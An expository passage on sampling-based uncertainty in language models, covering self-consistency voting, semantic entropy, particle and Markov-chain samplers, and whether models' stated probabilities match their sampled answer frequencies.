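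Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, tested a probabilistic adapter on models with 7 to 30 billion weights. Training took about 1.2 times the resources of ordinary LoRA, and calibration error fell by 84% in the best case, while accuracy stayed competitive. Better calibration can come with lower accuracy, however. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) compared its own method with BLoB, which fits a variational posterior to the adapter's weights and has about 1.5 times as many parameters as ordinary LoRA. On a model with 7 billion weights, BLoB was better calibrated but less accurate on almost every task.

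Sampling is possible at this scale too. Sommer and Rügamer cite an experiment that sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3. A score for recognising unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but the model's loss on English text also rose, from 4.20 to 4.40. Both approaches treat the frozen weights as known exactly, so even a perfect posterior over the other weights would leave out uncertainty about what the model had already learned.

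## Repeated answers from a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its weights are fixed. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(x | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × p(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

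For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the model's distribution over answers stays the same. Asking again in a fresh conversation therefore produces another sample but gives the model no new evidence, unless it can look something up. The samples are independent, so there is no burn-in or autocorrelation. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compared five sessions in which a small model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. The model's success rates varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce.

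### When the frequencies are a posterior

The first stage of training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that came next. The best possible predictor would average over every situation that could have produced the text so far, weighting each by its posterior probability. Its answers would be draws from a Bayesian prediction, so given the earlier coin's record of seven heads in ten tosses, it would continue with heads two-thirds of the time.

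*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests whether real models behave like this, using the martingale property. This property means that if a Bayesian predictor invents further tosses and adds them to the record, its prediction should stay the same on average, because invented data contain no evidence.

Even a perfect predictor of text would not necessarily give the probability that an answer is true. If most people who write about a question repeat the same mistake, the predictor should usually repeat it too. Users can also change the distribution with a setting called temperature, τ. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens.

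Later training often rewards correct answers, which changes the distribution further. As with the bets on the light switch, a model that always gives the most probable answer is right more often than one that matches the probabilities, so it earns more reward. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, and the frequency of that answer then doesn't indicate how likely it is to be wrong.

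### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability p. A majority of n answers, with n odd, is right with probability

Σ n! / [j! (n − j)!] × pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n

| Answers | Single answers right 60% of the time | Single answers right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

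Sampling more answers makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. If that answer were correct on half of a test's questions and wrong on the other half, accuracy would stay at 50% however many answers the model gave.

The average accuracy of single answers therefore doesn't determine how voting will affect accuracy. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs several sets of questions on which single answers are right 75% of the time. In one set, the model gets two-thirds of the questions right every time and each of the others right 25% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy towards 67%. In another, it gets about half the questions right every time and each of the others right 51% of the time. Voting then raises accuracy towards 100%, but each of the 51% questions needs nearly 7,000 answers for the vote to be right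 95% of the time.

When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half the vote. If a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, the correct answer will usually win a vote among many samples.

### Self-consistency and what it gains

Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the program counts only the final answers. The counts give a Monte Carlo estimate of each answer's total probability over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it.

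*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early gain of 18 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table compares this with results from Bay and Yearick, Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) and Loo's *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025). MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and the LSAT is the American law school admission test.

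| Model | Test | Answers per question | One answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 40 | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | Up to 10,000 | 77% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 64 | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | LSAT | 5 | 63.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 | LSAT | 5 | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MATH-500 | 15 | 98.0% | 99.6% |

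The number of tokens, and so the cost, rises roughly in proportion to the number of answers. Loo argues that a gain of 1.6 points is not worth 15 times the tokens, but it removes four-fifths of the errors, which could matter a lot in some uses. The evidence is thin, though, because the gain amounts to four questions if the test had 250, as it did for the smaller model in the study. (Loo also had a second model choose among the answers instead of counting them.) Similarly, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 errors on the LSAT, but GPT-5 had scored 98.8% with single answers in another run, so the usual gain may be smaller.

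The small Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 stopped improving after about 64 answers. By 256 answers, it had produced the correct answer at least once for 88% of the problems, but the vote chose the correct answer for only 45%. A program that could recognise correct answers, such as a proof checker, would raise accuracy to 88%.

On GPQA Diamond, voting made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate on 57% of the questions but raised its average accuracy. This can happen because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. Voting can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on a question where the right answer has a probability of 20% and a wrong one has 50%, but it can raise accuracy by up to 60 points where the right answer is the most likely one, at 40%.

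Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer if at least six of the first eight answers agreed, and taking 64 answers otherwise. This used 63% as many answers as always taking 64 and was about as accurate, but no version of the rule was meaningfully more accurate. *Best-of-∞* (2025) uses a more principled rule, which stops sampling once there is enough statistical evidence that the leading answer is the model's most probable one. Such rules find the most probable answer with fewer samples, but don't check whether it is correct.

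Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models. On MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 32-billion-parameter model matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. Across eight models, taking a vote over eight answers instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, which removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain count.

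### Agreement as a measure of confidence

The share of answers that agree can also serve as a confidence score, but for open questions a program must first decide which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues developed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues applied to detecting made-up answers in *Nature* in 2024, does this with a second language model. As *HalluScan* (2026) explains, the program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If group k contains a share pₖ of the answers, the score is

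H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Semantic entropy is 0 for ten answers with the same meaning, 0.69 for an even split between two meanings, and 2.30 for ten different meanings. It depends only on the model's own distribution, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues that measured how often semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one. It did so 88% of the time for errors that varied between samples, but only 46% of the time for errors that the model repeated in all fifteen samples, where chance is 50%.

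Repeated errors are common on hard questions. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people on a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the full-sized model's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. With 50 answers, the typical Monte Carlo error in the agreement is at most 0.07, so drawing more would not have fixed the overconfidence. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its answers agreed less often. An exploratory check found similar overconfidence in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

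More answers do help to rank questions by how likely the model is to be right. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. In mathematics, scoring by agreement between answers gave 71% with two answers and 79% with eight. Averaging the model's stated confidence gave 73% and 81%. The average of agreement and stated confidence gave 84% with only two answers, so combining the two signals helped more than increasing the number of answers to eight for either one.

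### Particles: weighting partial answers

A program can also draw from a deliberately altered version of the model's distribution. If an answer must obey a rule, such as being valid computer code, the model's distribution acts as the prior and the rule as the likelihood. The target is then the posterior over answers that obey the rule.

A program that only blocks forbidden tokens as they come up doesn't sample from this posterior. Suppose a model begins with A or B equally often, but only 2% of its continuations from A obey the rule, compared with 80% from B. Half the program's answers will begin with A, while the share under the posterior is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or 2.4%.

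Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, correct this with a particle method. The program keeps many partial answers, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each partial answer.
2. Give each one a weight for how well the extension fits the target.
3. Draw a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that promising partial answers are copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

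With 100 particles in the example, about 50 begin with A and get a weight of 0.02 each, while the others get 0.80 each. After the third step only two or three particles begin with A, which matches the posterior. This is importance sampling applied in stages, and it avoids completing many answers that began badly. Lew and colleagues report that the method takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that keeps the most probable partial answers. Loula and colleagues extended the approach in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025).

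Mathematics problems usually have no simple rule to check, so *Rollout Roulette* (Puri et al., 2025) uses a reward model, a network trained to score reasoning, as an approximate likelihood. A search that always keeps the highest-scoring partial answers also keeps those that the reward model has overrated. Random resampling gives lower-scoring ones some chance of surviving. The paper reports that accuracy improved with computation 4 to 16 times as fast as in comparable deterministic searches. However, particles with a common ancestor have the same beginning, so a hundred of them may contain far fewer than a hundred independent attempts.

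### Markov chains over whole answers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, target the language model's own distribution raised to a power, p(x)^α, and then rescaled, without using a rule or reward model. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Raising the distribution to a power is the same operation as cooling the posterior over a network's weights, and it helps only if the model's more probable answers are more often correct.

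Lowering the temperature gives a different distribution from the power distribution, because it sharpens the probabilities of each token separately rather than those of whole answers. Suppose one answer begins with A and has probability 0.4, while three begin with B and have probability 0.2 each. Under the power distribution with α = 2, the answer beginning with A gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the other three get a total of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the sampler begins with A 57% of the time. At the corresponding temperature of ½, the first token's weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so the sampler begins with A only 31% of the time.

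Rescaling p(x)^α would require a sum over every possible answer, so Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings. The program builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it tries ten times to revise the text so far. Each time, it picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new text by the usual rule, with p(x)^α in place of the product of prior and likelihood.

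Karan and Du tested this on three small models, using α = 4 for the reasoning tests. The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with those from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
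| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, accounts for about three-quarters of the gain on each test. Power sampling adds another four to six points and generates about nine times as many tokens. The main comparison doesn't include a vote over nine ordinary answers, which would use a similar number of tokens.

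With N attempts per block of B tokens, an answer of T tokens needs about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This is 8.8 times as many for the reported average answer of 679 tokens, and would be 130 times as many for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Ten attempts are also few for a Markov chain, so the draws are not guaranteed to follow the target distribution by then. Accuracy rose by at most four points between two attempts and ten and then levelled off, but this doesn't show that the chain reached the target, because accuracy would also level off if the chain were stuck near one answer.

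*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) retested the method in October 2026, with less encouraging results. It used Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8% on 30 problems from 2025, but taking the most likely token at each step gave 13.3%. Accuracy on 90 earlier problems stayed at 10.0%. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text can be very probable under a language model, so a sampler that favours probable text may produce more of it.

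Others have tried to make the method faster. Most tokens are nearly certain given what precedes them, so rewriting from a random position often changes little. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewrites where the next token is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with particles and reports similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

### Training a model to draw the samples

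Particle methods and Markov chains repeat their computation for every question. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu et al., 2023) moves most of that computation into training. Here X is a question, Y is its answer and Z is the unseen reasoning that connects them. The posterior over Z is hard to sample because a language model generates text from left to right, but Z must fit an answer that comes after it.

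They train the model as a generative flow network, which aims to produce each possible Z with a probability proportional to a given score. When the score is the model's joint probability of X, Z and Y, the target distribution is the posterior over Z given X and Y. If three lines of reasoning score 4, 4 and 2, the trained model should produce them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average score, a model that always produced the first would already be optimal.

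*Proof Flow* (2024) applies the idea to formal proofs, where it could help a program find several different strategies. Each draw then takes a single pass through the model. But training is never perfect, and more draws converge only on the distribution the model has learned.

### Stated and sampled probabilities

A user can also ask a model for a probability directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about pairs of events such as rainy and cold weather. For any two events,

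P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers violated this and similar equations in the same directions as people's answers do. Answers to a repeated question also varied most when their average was near 0.5. Larger models were more coherent, though none was perfectly coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the Bayesian sampler, which attributes people's errors to their drawing only a few samples and correcting towards 0.5, also describes the models. They concede that the results don't distinguish the Bayesian sampler from the rival theory of noisy counting. The models also had to reply with only a number, so the "samples" may only describe how strongly the answers are pulled towards 0.5.

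Newer models do much better, at least on problems that supply the evidence. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them in October 2026. In one type of problem, the prompt contained a news source's track record and a report from that source. Separate prompts asked how likely the report was to be true, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful or if it was careless. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful, 0.9 that the report is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that it is true if the source is careless, its direct answer for the report should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

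GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from such calculations by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Other models had larger gaps, and Potash reworded some questions to find out whether these were random. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap was the same in every wording, and averaging would not remove that part. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate.

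Even when a prompt states an exact probability, a model may not sample accordingly. *Failure to Mix* (2025) told Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with 45% probability and otherwise "0". It answered "1" in two of 100 separate calls. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found the same tendency to favor the likelier option in newer models. When the prompt specified unequal probabilities for two actions, Gemma 4 chose the likelier one in all 23,040 answers it gave without reasoning first. When Qwen3.8 reasoned first, its average error doubled from 9 to 18 percentage points. People, by contrast, tend to choose each option in proportion to its probability.

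The frequency of a model's answers and the probability it states are therefore separate measurements, and researchers have tried to align them through training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to make their answers follow a distribution stated in the prompt. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) instead trains the small model Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how often its sampled answers agree. Without this training, models of about this size report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. The planned version of the experiment failed, and only a variant devised afterwards worked. A model trained this way would also be overconfident when its sampled answers agree on a wrong answer. GPT-4.1, for example, would report at least 80% confidence on many science questions that it gets wrong almost half the time.
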